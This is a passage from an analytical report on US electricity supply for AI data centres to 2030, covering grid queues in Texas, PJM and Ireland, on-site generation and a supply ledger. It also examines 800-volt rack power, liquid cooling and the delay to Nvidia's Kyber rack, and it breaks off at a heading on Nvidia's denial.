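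The interconnection study is the easiest step to speed up. In June 2026 FERC found that it should take no more than 60 to 90 days for a large site, though it takes about nine months in some regions, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*.

Texas has replaced its old procedure, in which ERCOT studied sites one at a time and each large newcomer could force engineers to redo the studies of projects further along (ERCOT, 2026). Under rules that the state's utility commission approved in June, ERCOT now studies all eligible sites of 75 MW or more together. Applicants to the first group, called Batch Zero, had to submit technical studies by 10 July 2026. ERCOT plans to tell each applicant in spring 2027 how many of the requested megawatts the grid can supply, which may be none. Developers must then commit money by about June,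 and the final transmission plan follows in the autumn.

The slowest step after that is building a new transmission line, which the IEA estimated in 2025 takes four to eight years in an advanced economy. A Texas site that needs one would therefore get its full power in late 2031 at the earliest, while a site that needs only a transformer could start years sooner.

PJM has no special study procedure for large customers, and much of the work falls to local utilities. One of them, Dominion Energy in northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that its largest new customers could wait up to seven years. A data centre that wants full, uninterrupted service would probably have to wait until every necessary upgrade is complete, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

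Ireland shows what can happen when a grid runs short of capacity. In early 2022 its grid operator, EirGrid, almost entirely stopped offering new data centre connections around Dublin and did not expect to resume before 2028. In December 2025 the regulator reopened the process to developers who provide generation or storage, on or near the site, equal to their demand. These developers can now apply, but they have to wait for the generation or storage to be built.

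| Grid | Application and study | Upgrades and energisation |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | No common timetable for large customers; PJM proposed a one-year study in November 2026 | Up to seven years in total for the largest sites in northern Virginia, by Dominion's 2024 estimate |
| ERCOT | July 2026 to spring 2027 for Batch Zero | Final plan in autumn 2027, then months to four years or more of construction |
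| Ireland | Near-freeze around Dublin from 2022, reopened with conditions in December 2025 | No new grid capacity expected around Dublin before 2028 |

### Why the queues overstate demand

Requests to connect large sites in Texas rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Walton (2026) reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* that they had reached 474 GW by August 2026. The highest demand ERCOT has served is 85.5 GW.

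Nobody expects developers to build all of this. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks down the queue as it stood in April 2026:

| Stage | Requests | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under ERCOT's review | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to draw power, not yet running | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
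| Running | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

Applying for a grid connection costs little, and a place in the queue is valuable. A company that needs one gigawatt may apply to four utilities and build wherever it gets power first, which adds four gigawatts to the national total of requests though it will use only one. A landowner with no customer may also apply, because land sells for far more with a grid connection.

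Regulators are trying to deter false requests. In June, FERC told grid operators to have applicants disclose similar requests elsewhere. A draft Texas rule also required this disclosure, along with a study fee of at least $100,000, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. The draft set security at $50,000 per megawatt, according to the National Law Review. For a one-gigawatt site, the security would be $50 million, too much for most speculators but only about a thousandth of the site's cost.

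Estimates of the serious part of the Texas queue run from about 20 to 50 GW, which is at most about a tenth of the total. Enverus, an energy data company, expected 55 projects totalling 21.7 GW to enter Batch Zero and another 37 GW to wait for later batches. The first figure is very close to the 22 GW that had met ERCOT's study requirements in April, but the utilities' figures are higher. CenterPoint, which serves Houston, expected 14 GW from its own customers to qualify (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). AEP Texas had contracts for 41 GW through 2030, although it warned that the dates depend on available resources.

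Recent forecasts based on utilities' requests imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production in six years, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). ERCOT, which produces those forecasts, says they are wrong.

### Power plants for the new demand

PJM's problem is a shortage of generating capacity. It expects peak demand to grow by about 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and data centres account for roughly 30 GW of that growth, according to POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. About 15 GW of generating capacity has retired since 2022.

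To make sure there will be enough power plants, PJM holds auctions in which owners promise to have their plants available in a future year. The summer 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, fell 6.8 GW short of PJM's reliability requirement, after a 6.6 GW shortfall in the previous auction. The requirement includes a reserve for extreme weather and breakdowns, so a shortfall makes blackouts more likely but does not mean that PJM will run out of power on an ordinary day.

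High prices have attracted many proposals. In August PJM accepted 715 projects totalling 201.5 GW for study, half of it gas. Many will come too late for 2030, if they are built at all. PJM's studies take one to two years, and Epoch AI estimates that building a very large power plant takes two to three. A project that entered the study in August 2026 could therefore start up between mid-2029 and mid-2031. Projects that miss a study round wait even longer. The nuclear company Oklo said that missing the current round would delay its 750 MW project in Virginia by at least 18 months, and FERC refused to reinstate the project (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*).

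Projects with a signed connection agreement may still not be built. Developers of 51 GW of PJM projects have one, but PJM says many are not building or have run into slow state permits and supply shortages. PJM has proposed a fast track for large plants that would review up to ten requests a year, according to Troutman Energy Report's *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track* (2026). This would help a few very large plants but cannot clear a list of 715.

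Texas builds generation faster. Latitude Media reports that the state added about 23 GW in 2024 and 2025. Much of this was solar and batteries, so it does not provide 23 GW around the clock.

### Federal, state and local rules

In the US, federal regulators oversee the wholesale electricity market and interstate transmission lines, while states control sales to customers and the siting of power plants. Proposals to speed up data centres tend to involve both levels of government, which can delay them.

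FERC's June 2026 orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates cover customers of 50 MW or more. They ask for faster studies, published cost estimates and financial guarantees, so that other customers do not pay for upgrades to serve a data centre that never opens. They also ask for quicker review of power plants built within two substations of the data centre they serve. FERC did not claim authority over the connections. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that the operators filed their answers on 16 November and that PJM proposed studying a large customer and new power plants together in a one-year review. FERC has yet to rule on PJM's proposal.

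Neither of PJM's two emergency measures has won full approval from FERC. The first was a special purchase of 6.8 GW of new supply, on contracts of up to 15 years, to cover the auction shortfall. *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026) reported at the end of September that FERC had approved only part of this plan because of concerns over who would pay, and that PJM had postponed the purchase. On 9 October FERC rejected most of the second measure, which would have let data centres that bring no new supply connect if PJM could cut their power first in a shortage. FERC found that this plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

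FERC had earlier denied a complaint from PJM's market monitor that sought to give PJM authority to turn large customers away, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*. New data centres can therefore still connect when PJM is short of power plants, leaving everyone on the grid with a thinner reserve. This is one reason to expect more of PJM's forecast demand to materialise than its supply figures suggest.

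In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on 3 August while ERCOT and the utility commission audit data centre projects. The audit applies to up to 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*) and covers their owners, water use, expected power demand and plans for on-site generation. ERCOT was aiming to finish in December. The energy research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of projects and cost them up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The commission has since let ERCOT continue with Batch Zero during the audit, so the effect on power before 2030 may be only a few months' delay.

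Texas now also requires large data centres to stay connected to the grid through brief voltage dips. When lightning strikes a line, the voltage dips for a fraction of a second, and a data centre may switch to its own batteries. If several large sites do this at once, the grid suddenly has far more generation than demand. ERCOT identified four groups of sites that could together drop more than 3.2 GW in this way. An industry representative put the cost of the requirement at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*.

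Local opposition may limit supply for longer. In September the board of Loudoun County, at the centre of Virginia's data centre cluster, voted to pause new data centre applications, according to a headline beside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. A proposal for a three-year moratorium in Virginia followed in October. A pause on new applications does not affect approved sites, so most of its effect would come near the end of the decade, when those sites are full.

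### Building power on site

Developers who cannot wait for a grid connection can generate their own electricity. Enverus counts 23 Texas projects, totalling about 12 GW, that have bypassed the queue this way.

Gas turbines are the usual choice. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's largest turbines, told investors in December 2025 that its orders and reservations would reach about 80 GW by the end of the year. It planned to produce about 20 GW a year from mid-2026, so filling them would take about four years. A buyer without a reservation would probably have to wait until 2029 or 2030. Much of the output will go to utilities and to customers outside the US.

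Smaller turbines and piston engines arrive sooner but burn more fuel for each kilowatt-hour. Musk's xAI ran part of its first Memphis site on truck-mounted turbines while it waited for grid power, and drew protests over air pollution. An off-grid site also needs spare machines to cover repairs and breakdowns. A site that needs ten turbines and keeps two spares pays for a fifth more capacity than it uses.

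Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction without burning it, and manufacturers can deliver them within months. Their drawback is limited production. Bloom Energy, the leading supplier, planned to double its production capacity to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. The utility group AEP agreed to pay $2.65 billion for about 900 MW of fuel cells, or roughly $2,900 a kilowatt.

Solar panels with batteries avoid the wait for gas turbines and the need for a pipeline, but they take up a lot of land. A site that draws one gigawatt uses 24 GWh a day. Panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their rated power on average, so the site would need at least 4 GW of panels, covering roughly 100 square kilometres, and about 16 GWh of batteries to get through the night. At $1 a watt for panels and $200 a kilowatt-hour for batteries, this would cost about $7 billion. The site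 would still need backup for a week of cloud, so most developers who use solar combine it with gas.

Nuclear power can make only a small contribution by 2030. Restarting a closed reactor is the quickest option, but few are in good enough condition. The owner of the undamaged 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, plans to restart it in 2027 to supply Microsoft, at a cost of about $1.6 billion. Google has agreed to buy most of the power from a 615 MW reactor in Iowa that is due back in early 2029. The last large reactors built in the US, two units in Georgia totalling 2.2 GW, cost about $35 billion and were finished seven years late.

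Some companies have proposed putting data centres in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. In January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites, and Google plans to test two prototypes in 2027. But Google projects that launch costs will not fall far enough until the mid-2030s, so these plans will not relieve the grid before 2030.

| Route | Capital cost per kW | Time to first power | Main limit before 2030 |
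|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | About $2,000 to $2,500 | Three to four years for a new order | Factory output |
| Fuel cells | About $2,900 | Months | Factory output |
| Solar with batteries | About $7,000 for each kW supplied round the clock | One to two years after permits | Land and cloudy weeks |
| Restarted reactors | About $1,900 at Three Mile Island | Three to four years | Very few suitable plants |
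| New large reactors | About $16,000 in Georgia | Ten years or more | Construction time |

On-site plants save less on grid charges than developers might hope. FERC has found it unreasonable for large sites to subtract their own generation from their demand when a grid operator calculates transmission charges. A site that relies on the grid for stability or backup will have to pay for that service, even if the site draws no power in most hours.

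### Transformers and switchgear

Nearly every route needs transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, which isolates equipment when something fails. Data centres buy both from the same manufacturers as utilities, solar farms and factories. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. It estimated that supply of large transformers would fall 30% short of demand that year. High-voltage circuit breakers can also take two years or more to arrive.

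A 144-week wait for a transformer is almost three years. A developer can shorten the effective delay by ordering before the site has a permit, so that the wait overlaps with the grid study and construction, which take a long time anyway. This favours the largest companies, which can order transformers in bulk and send them to whichever site is ready, while their smaller competitors wait longer.

### The comparison with China

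China is adding generating capacity much faster than the US. It added about 540 GW in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration, while the US Energy Information Administration counted about 53 GW of large new plants in the US. The tenfold gap overstates the difference in usable electricity, because solar and wind made up about four-fifths of the Chinese total. But China's electricity consumption rose by about 500 TWh that year, slightly more than the 485 TWh that the IEA estimates all the world's data centres used.

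A Chinese AI company is therefore much less likely than an American one to run short of power. It is more likely to run short of chips, since US export controls restrict its access to the best ones. Plentiful power partly makes up for this, because the company can run more chips even if each is less efficient. China's power supply does not help American developers, whose sites must draw on American power plants.

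### What a higher bid can buy

Optimists point out that electricity costs little compared with the chips, and the same is true of almost everything needed to get it. Huang estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion to $60 billion. A gas plant at $2,500 a kilowatt would add 4% to 5% to that, and meeting the Texas voltage standard would add 1% to 2%. PJM's special purchase capped the average price of new capacity at $555 per megawatt-day, or about $200 million a year for a gigawatt. A year of idle equipment costs $7 billion or more, so paying double for a power plant would save money if it got the site running a year sooner.

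By bidding high, AI companies can secure the next free turbine, persuade a bitcoin miner to give up its grid connection, or get a site in a less crowded region. Some of these purchases add nothing to the country's total supply but give AI companies a larger share of it. This is probably why forecasts of an imminent power shortage have so often been too pessimistic about the biggest buyers.

Money does much less to shorten delays caused by queues or public decisions. Oklo could not pay to re-enter PJM's study. No developer can pay ERCOT to publish the Batch Zero plan before studying the other projects, or pay a county board to lift a moratorium. New transmission lines face several such delays because they need permits, as well as land from many owners along the route.

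BloombergNEF's estimate for the Texas audit also suggests that companies plan around these delays. The estimated cost of $15 billion across 49.8 GW is about $300 million per gigawatt, but four months of idle chips and other equipment would cost more than $2 billion per gigawatt. The lower figure makes sense if most of the affected developers had not yet bought their computers.

### A supply ledger to 2030

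From these figures, we can roughly estimate how much more power US data centres could get from the start of 2026 to the end of 2030. "Firm" power has approval or committed generation. "Likely" power has passed the main studies or has a specific plan behind it, and "speculative" power still lacks a plant, a permit or a place in the transmission plan.

In Texas, the 3.2 GW approved in April but not yet running counts as firm, and the 22 GW that had met study requirements counts as likely. Reaching BloombergNEF's estimate of 50 GW would take another 25 GW. In PJM, 30 GW of data centre growth spread evenly over six years is 5 GW a year, or 15 GW from 2025 to 2028. Subtracting the 6.8 GW auction shortfall leaves about 8 GW with committed generation. The shortfall counts as likely because PJM is trying to cover it and cannot refuse the customers. The 10 GW of growth after 2028 is speculative.

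No comparable public count exists for the rest of the country, so the ledger's entry for it is based on the assumption that it matches PJM. The ledger lists the 12 GW of on-site projects in Texas as likely. The speculative entry for on-site power elsewhere is based on an assumed 12 GW more of gas and four years of Bloom's output at 2 GW a year.

| Added power for US data centres, 2026–2030 | Firm | Likely | Speculative |
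|---|---|---|---|
| Texas grid | 3 GW | 22 GW | 25 GW |
| PJM grid | 8 GW | 7 GW | 10 GW |
| Other US grids (assumed) | 8 GW | 7 GW | 10 GW |
| On-site power in Texas | – | 12 GW | – |
| On-site power elsewhere | – | – | 20 GW |
| Restarted reactor in Iowa | – | 1 GW | – |
| Total | 19 GW | 49 GW | 65 GW |
| Running total | 19 GW | 68 GW | 133 GW |

The US had about 15 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, half of Epoch AI's estimate for the world. If it keeps that share, it would need to add 30 GW by the end of 2030 under the threefold growth in the IEA's forecast, 75 GW under the sixfold growth that Gartner's figures imply, and about 140 GW under the trend in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*.

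The firm and likely entries are enough to meet the IEA's forecast twice over and nearly enough to meet Gartner's. Matching Epoch AI's trend would take nearly everything in the ledger and a little more, including power plants that nobody has started to build. Electricity supply will therefore probably not stop growth before 2030, but it makes the fastest forecasts hard to believe for the US.

The ledger could understate the available power. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expected the US to add about 20 GW in 2026, more than all the firm entries, so public filings may lag well behind construction. Five years at that pace would add 100 GW. The demand figures assume sites draw their full rated capacity, but those Epoch AI tracks draw 60% to 80% of it on average. If grid operators planned for actual draw, the same plants and lines could serve more sites.

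The estimate may also be too high because it does not subtract the growth of data centres that do no AI work, and some on-site projects may later move to the grid and be counted twice. Its weakest assumption is the one about other US grids. White & Case reports that PJM expects to host as much as 70% of future US data centres, which would leave much less for the rest of the country, though that share is hard to reconcile with the contracts Texas utilities have already signed. The 22 GW in Texas is the largest single entry outside the speculative column, and ERCOT will tell those developers in spring 2027 how much of it the grid can carry.

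## Whether denser racks can be powered and cooled

Once a site has enough power, the operator has to deliver it to the racks and remove the same amount of energy as heat. The total does not depend on how tightly the chips are packed. A gigawatt of IT power could run about 8,300 racks of 120 kilowatts or 1,700 racks of 600 kilowatts, but the denser arrangement is much harder to build. Nvidia has moved towards denser racks anyway because of the wiring between chips.

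### Why the chips are packed so closely

A large AI model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it across many, which have to exchange intermediate results at every layer. According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), each GPU in a Vera Rubin rack can send about 1.8 terabytes a second to the other 71. Data going to a GPU in another rack has to pass through network cards that carry 0.2 terabytes a second, a ninth as much.

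The fast links run over copper, and at these speeds an electrical signal fades within a metre or two. Huntington and Tu's *800 VDC Architecture*, a white paper Nvidia published in 2026, gives this limit as the reason for dense racks. Optical links reach much farther, but they need parts at each end to convert between electricity and light. ServeTheHome, a server hardware review site, notes that copper saves a lot of power and is more reliable. Huang said in 2024 that optics would have used 20 kilowatts in a Blackwell rack, a sixth of the rack's power. Patel and colleagues judged that plug-in optical modules made a 576-GPU version of Blackwell too expensive to be worth running.

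The Blackwell rack drew about 120 kilowatts, more than many data centres could support, so Nvidia also sold a version that spread the 72 GPUs over two racks. Vera Rubin has no such version, although customers can still buy Rubin chips in ordinary eight-GPU servers. The Vera Rubin rack draws about 190 or 230 kilowatts, depending on whether the owner limits each chip to 1,800 or 2,300 watts. According to Chu and colleagues, the higher setting adds 20% to the rack's power but much less to its performance, and several large customers run their chips below the maximum. Owners short of cooling can also limit their chips' power this way.

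The next step was supposed to be a rack with five times the power of Blackwell's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025).

### From 54 volts to 800

The difficulty of wiring such a rack follows from one formula:

**current = power ÷ voltage**

Copper bars called busbars carry direct current (DC) at 54 volts inside today's racks. A 600-kilowatt rack would need 600,000 ÷ 54, or about 11,000 amperes, which is as much as the main connections of 55 American houses can carry at 200 amperes each. At 800 volts, it would need 750 amperes. The heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so the same bar would lose about 1/220 as much heat at the higher voltage. Engineers would give up part of that saving by using much thinner bars.

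In 2025 Nvidia argued that 54-volt racks run into physical limits above 200 kilowatts. Its stronger argument is that the power supplies for a one-megawatt rack would fill 64 units of height, more than a standard rack has, leaving no room for computers. The rack's copper bars would also weigh up to 200 kilograms, but their weight has attracted more attention than it deserves. Converge Digest reports an Nvidia estimate of "hundreds of thousands of tons" of copper for a one-gigawatt site, yet a thousand racks at 200 kilograms each need only 200 tonnes. Even at $15,000 a tonne, that copper would cost $3 million, on a site costing $50 billion or more.

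Nvidia has since found ways to deliver more power at 54 volts. Huntington and Tu put the limit of the first generation of rack power equipment at 145 kilowatts and that of the generation introduced with Vera Rubin at 330. The next generation, with liquid-cooled power supplies, will reach 570 kilowatts, still at 54 volts. Only the generation after that brings 800 volts all the way into the computing rack. No rack that Nvidia sells today therefore needs 800 volts, and the 600-kilowatt Kyber would have exceeded the 570-kilowatt limit by only 30 kilowatts.

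#### Conversion steps

In an ordinary AI data centre, a transformer lowers the grid's supply, often 13,800 volts, to 415 or 480 volts of alternating current (AC). Power supplies in each rack convert this to 54-volt direct current (DC), and smaller converters beside the chips lower it to about one volt. Backup systems may add further conversions. Each step loses some energy as heat.

In the full 800-volt design, equipment at the edge of the building converts the grid's AC into 800-volt DC in a single step. The power stays DC all the way to converters near the chips, which lower the voltage. Nvidia claims that this raises end-to-end efficiency by up to 5%, which could free up to 50 megawatts at a one-gigawatt site. This is a one-time gain, and if chips become 40% more efficient each year, they would match it in less than two months.

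Nvidia says in one place that switching from 415-volt AC to 800-volt DC lets the same copper conductor carry 85% more power, and in another that the gain is over 150%. An ideal three-phase AC circuit at 415 volts carries about 240 watts per ampere on each of its three wires, while an 800-volt DC circuit carries 400 on each of its two, a gain of 67%. Counting a fourth, neutral wire on the AC side raises the gain to about 120%, so Nvidia's higher figure must rest on a different comparison.

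#### Safety

High-voltage DC is harder to switch off than AC. An alternating current falls to zero 100 or 120 times a second, which helps put out the arc that forms when a switch opens. A direct current doesn't regularly fall to zero, so an arc can keep burning and injure a technician or start a fire.

Huntington and Tu describe connectors with a mechanical interlock and one pin shorter than the others. If someone starts to pull out the plug, the short pin loses contact first and the system cuts the power before the main contacts separate. Circuit breakers are a harder problem because conventional ones, though widely available, can take about 20 milliseconds to clear a fault at this voltage. A 230-kilowatt rack uses 4,600 joules in that time, so it needs either a second supply or enough stored energy to keep running. Solid-state breakers, which use semiconductors instead of moving contacts,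 act much faster but have a less mature supply chain. Inspectors also need to know the danger from DC arcs before they approve a whole hall, and the industry is still working out how to calculate it.

#### State of deployment

The first 800-volt product avoids most of these problems by keeping the high voltage within a row. It is a "power rack", which Nvidia planned to start producing in the third quarter of 2026. It takes AC from the existing building and supplies the computing racks beside it with up to about 660 kilowatts of 800-volt DC. The computing racks then have to convert the 800 volts to 54, which adds one conversion to the ordinary arrangement. The power rack prepares older buildings for later racks, but most of the promised efficiency will come only with the full design.

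According to Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*, a larger unit supplying up to two megawatts to a row of racks is due in 2027, and direct conversion from the grid will follow for new buildings. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft are developing the specifications together, and more than 80 companies are building products that follow them. In *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, Roach (2026) reported that Nvidia demonstrated 800-volt power at its engineering laboratory in July 2026.

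Large-scale use of 800-volt equipment may come later than planned. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that large shipments have slipped to 2028, while 400-volt DC systems are still on schedule to expand from 2026. The account is third-hand but plausible, because Nvidia had tied full production of 800-volt data centres to Kyber's launch in 2027.

Extra power equipment also uses some of the floor space that dense racks save. Lockwood examined an 800-volt power unit meant to stand beside each Kyber rack. It had seven 110-kilowatt supplies, enough for 600 kilowatts with one in reserve. Because the rack and its power unit fill two rack positions, a 600-kilowatt draw averages 300 kilowatts per position, only about a third more than Vera Rubin at its highest setting.

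These units also store energy to smooth the swings in power demand that can occur when GPUs working on one job all start or stop at once. Each power supply in Nvidia's power rack holds 1,200 joules, so a shelf of six could deliver its full 110 kilowatts for about 65 milliseconds. Optional batteries in the same rack provide 80 kilowatts for a minute. For slower swings, Nvidia recommends large batteries at the site's grid connection.

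### Following the heat outside

In a liquid-cooled rack, heat passes from the chip through a metal lid into a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels for coolant. The coolant, usually water with additives, collects heat from all the plates in the rack and flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU). There a heat exchanger passes the heat to a loop of facility water without mixing the two liquids. Pumps move that water to outdoor equipment that releases the heat into the air.

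This formula gives the flow a rack needs:

**heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise**

Warming one kilogram of water by 1 °C takes 4.18 kilojoules. If the water warms by 10 °C as it passes through the rack, each kilogram removes 41.8 kilojoules, so a 230-kilowatt rack needs 5.5 kilograms a second, or about 330 litres a minute. If air were used instead and warmed by the same amount, fans would have to move 19 cubic metres a second through the front of the rack, at about 50 kilometres an hour. The table assumes all the heat goes into the water.

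| Rack | Power | Current at 54 V | Current at 800 V | Water flow for a 10 °C rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 120 kW | 2,200 A | 150 A | 170 litres a minute |
| Vera Rubin, higher setting | 230 kW | 4,300 A | 290 A | 330 litres a minute |
| Kyber, as announced in 2025 | 600 kW | 11,100 A | 750 A | 860 litres a minute |
| One-megawatt rack | 1,000 kW | 18,500 A | 1,250 A | 1,440 litres a minute |

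Pumping 860 litres a minute through one rack takes wide pipes and strong pumps, but both are ordinary industrial equipment. Removing enough heat from each chip is harder.

#### Why warm water helps

Nvidia designed the Vera Rubin rack for coolant that arrives at 45 °C. Outside air can cool water only when the air is colder than the water, so warmer water can be cooled this way more often. When the air is cold enough, a dry cooler, which is a large radiator with fans, can replace a chiller, a refrigeration machine whose compressor uses a lot of power.

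Suppose the facility water has to be 4 °C cooler than the coolant it serves, and a dry cooler can bring water to within 6 °C of the outside air. With 45 °C coolant, dry coolers can handle all the heat until the outside air reaches 35 °C. With 25 °C coolant, they would need extra cooling equipment whenever the outside air is above 15 °C, which is much of the year in most of the US.

In hot deserts, this arrangement is not enough for part of the year. Phoenix, Arizona, passes 38 °C on more than a hundred days in a typical year. In the same example, facility water returns at 51 °C and has to be cooled to 41 °C. On a 38 °C day, a dry cooler could bring it down to 44 °C, and a chiller would have to remove the remaining 30% of the heat. At 43 °C outside, the chiller would have to remove 80%. Humidity does not affect a dry cooler, so one would work better in humid Singapore, where the temperature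 seldom reaches 35 °C, than in Phoenix.

Chillers that run only on the hottest afternoons use little energy over a year, but they still take up part of the site's grid connection. If a chiller moves five units of heat for each unit of electricity, a site with 100 megawatts of computers would need 16 megawatts for chillers at 43 °C. An operator who reserves that power all year cannot use it for chips. Nvidia suggests designing the wiring and controls so that computers can use the power whenever the chillers are off. This helps only if the computers can slow down on hot afternoons, when air conditioners are also straining the local grid.

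#### Water use

A one-gigawatt site would pump about 24 cubic metres of water a second around its racks, but this water stays in closed loops. Most of the water that data centres consume evaporates in cooling towers or in sprays that cool the air entering a radiator. Evaporating 1.5 litres removes about one kilowatt-hour of heat. A 100-megawatt site that removed all its heat by evaporation would lose about 3.6 million litres a day, while one with only dry coolers would lose almost none.

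Warm coolant saves water wherever it lets an operator replace evaporation with dry coolers. In a desert, the operator still has to choose between using water and using more electricity on the hottest days. In October 2026, Nvidia launched DSX POD, a reference design for Vera Rubin sites that it says will save both water and energy (DCD, *Nvidia launches DSX POD*), though the savings will be smallest in desert cities like Phoenix.

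#### Measured efficiency and failures

Nvidia's example budget for a 100-megawatt site allows 20 megawatts for cooling and other overhead, which is a PUE of 1.25. Cutting that to 1.10 would leave nearly 14% more power for computers. Some operators have little left to gain, such as Google, which reported an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centres in 2024. The Uptime Institute's survey that year found an industry average of 1.56. Neither average is for sites full of the newest racks. Nobody has a measured annual PUE for a site built around Vera Rubin, because it has not yet operated through a summer.

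Even a measured PUE can mislead when an operator moves from air to liquid cooling. Suppose a site's IT equipment uses 100 megawatts, including 10 for server fans, and overhead uses another 25. If liquid cooling cut fan power by 8 megawatts and nothing else changed, the site would use less electricity, but its PUE would worsen from 1.25 to 1.27.

Operators also tend to lose efficiency by keeping the coolant colder than necessary in case thousands of chips heat up at once. They do this because the usual CDU controls react only after a sensor detects a change. Nvidia promotes software, including work by the company Phaidra, that uses power readings to predict the heat, though the racks can run at 45 °C without it.

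The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that the companies assembling Blackwell racks, the first generation of dense racks, had needed months to fix overheating, leaking coolant and faulty connections between chips. Chu and colleagues add that internal cables were the main point of failure in assembly. Nvidia removed the cables from Vera Rubin's computing trays, which Huang says cut the time to assemble a tray from two hours to five minutes. The Blackwell repairs delayed that generation but did not stop its growth. They are one reason to expect an easier start for Vera Rubin, which reuses the same basic rack.

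Cooling failures can also begin outside the rack. In November 2025 a fault in the cooling plant of a data centre near Chicago halted trading on the CME futures exchange for about ten hours. Operators have less time to react to such a fault when racks are dense. If a 230-kilowatt rack and its pipes held 100 litres of water and the flow to the CDU stopped, the water would warm by 20 °C in about 36 seconds. Operators therefore need backup power for the pumps as well as the computers, and software that slows the chips as soon as cooling fails.

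#### After today's cold plates

Current cold plates are "single-phase", meaning the coolant stays liquid. How long they will be adequate depends on how much power each chip uses. If a chip must stay below 90 °C and the water arrives at 45 °C, the chip must be less than 45 °C warmer than the incoming water. For a 2,300-watt Rubin, that limits the rise to about 0.02 °C per watt. A package with twice the power would need to conduct heat twice as well. Nvidia already puts liquid metal between Rubin's lid and its cold plate, and gold-plates the lid so the metal doesn't corrode it.

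The simplest way to cool a hotter chip is to use colder water. Coolant at 25 °C would be 65 degrees below the chip's temperature limit and allow 44% more power per chip than coolant at 45 °C, but it would require the chillers that the warmer water was meant to avoid.

Two-phase cold plates boil a refrigerant inside the plate. Boiling a kilogram of a typical refrigerant absorbs 150 to 200 kilojoules, about four times as much as a kilogram of water absorbs when it warms by 10 °C, so the pumps can move less liquid. However, the system has to contain vapour under pressure, and many suitable refrigerants belong to a family of long-lasting chemicals that European regulators want to restrict. Microsoft is working on a third approach, etching coolant channels into the back of the chip. In 2025 it reported that these channels removed heat up to three times as well as cold plates in laboratory tests.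 Manufacturers would have to build the channels into every chip, so the approach is unlikely to matter much before the end of the decade.

### The Kyber delay

Huang said he announced the 600-kilowatt rack early, in March 2025, because customers had to plan land and power two to three years ahead, according to DCD's *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. The rack's design has since changed.

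The 2025 prototype had 72 computing blades. The version Nvidia showed in March 2026 had 36, and Lockwood wondered whether it had become a 300-kilowatt rack. Patel and colleagues counted four GPU packages on each new blade, up from two, so the total was still 144 packages. If each package now has two dies and draws as much power as an ordinary Rubin, the rack would need about 380 to 460 kilowatts, which is within the range of Nvidia's planned 54-volt equipment.

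#### One circuit board

In its report of 6 July 2026, SemiAnalysis blamed the midplane for Kyber's delay to 2028. The midplane is a circuit board that stands upright in the middle of the rack, with computing blades plugged into one side and switch blades into the other, so the rack doesn't need the thick bundles of cable used in today's racks. The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* quotes SemiAnalysis as saying the board "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint".

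Each of the 144 GPUs sends and receives data over 72 pairs of wires, so the rack has 10,368 pairs, split between two midplanes. If each pair had a one-in-10,000 chance of a defect, about 40% of midplanes would have at least one. A technician can replace a bad cable, but a bad path deep inside a midplane may mean scrapping the whole board. *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, a report by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, says the midplane has 78 layers, made by pressing together three 26-layer boards. That detail comes from an unnamed technical analysis, so it is less certain than the delay itself.

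Nvidia had two other ways to link more than 72 GPUs, and SemiAnalysis reported problems with both. The first joined two existing racks back to back with copper. Nvidia dropped it after cloud companies objected to the awkward layout and the maintenance work, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*. The second is the eight-rack optical system, which SemiAnalysis had already expected only in small test volumes and now thought might also be late.

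The reported cancellation of the four-die Rubin Ultra was probably also due to manufacturing problems. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly scaled back to dual die design*, a package with four of the largest possible dies and 16 stacks of memory could warp under heat and mechanical stress, and too many packages would fail in production.

#### Nvidia's denial

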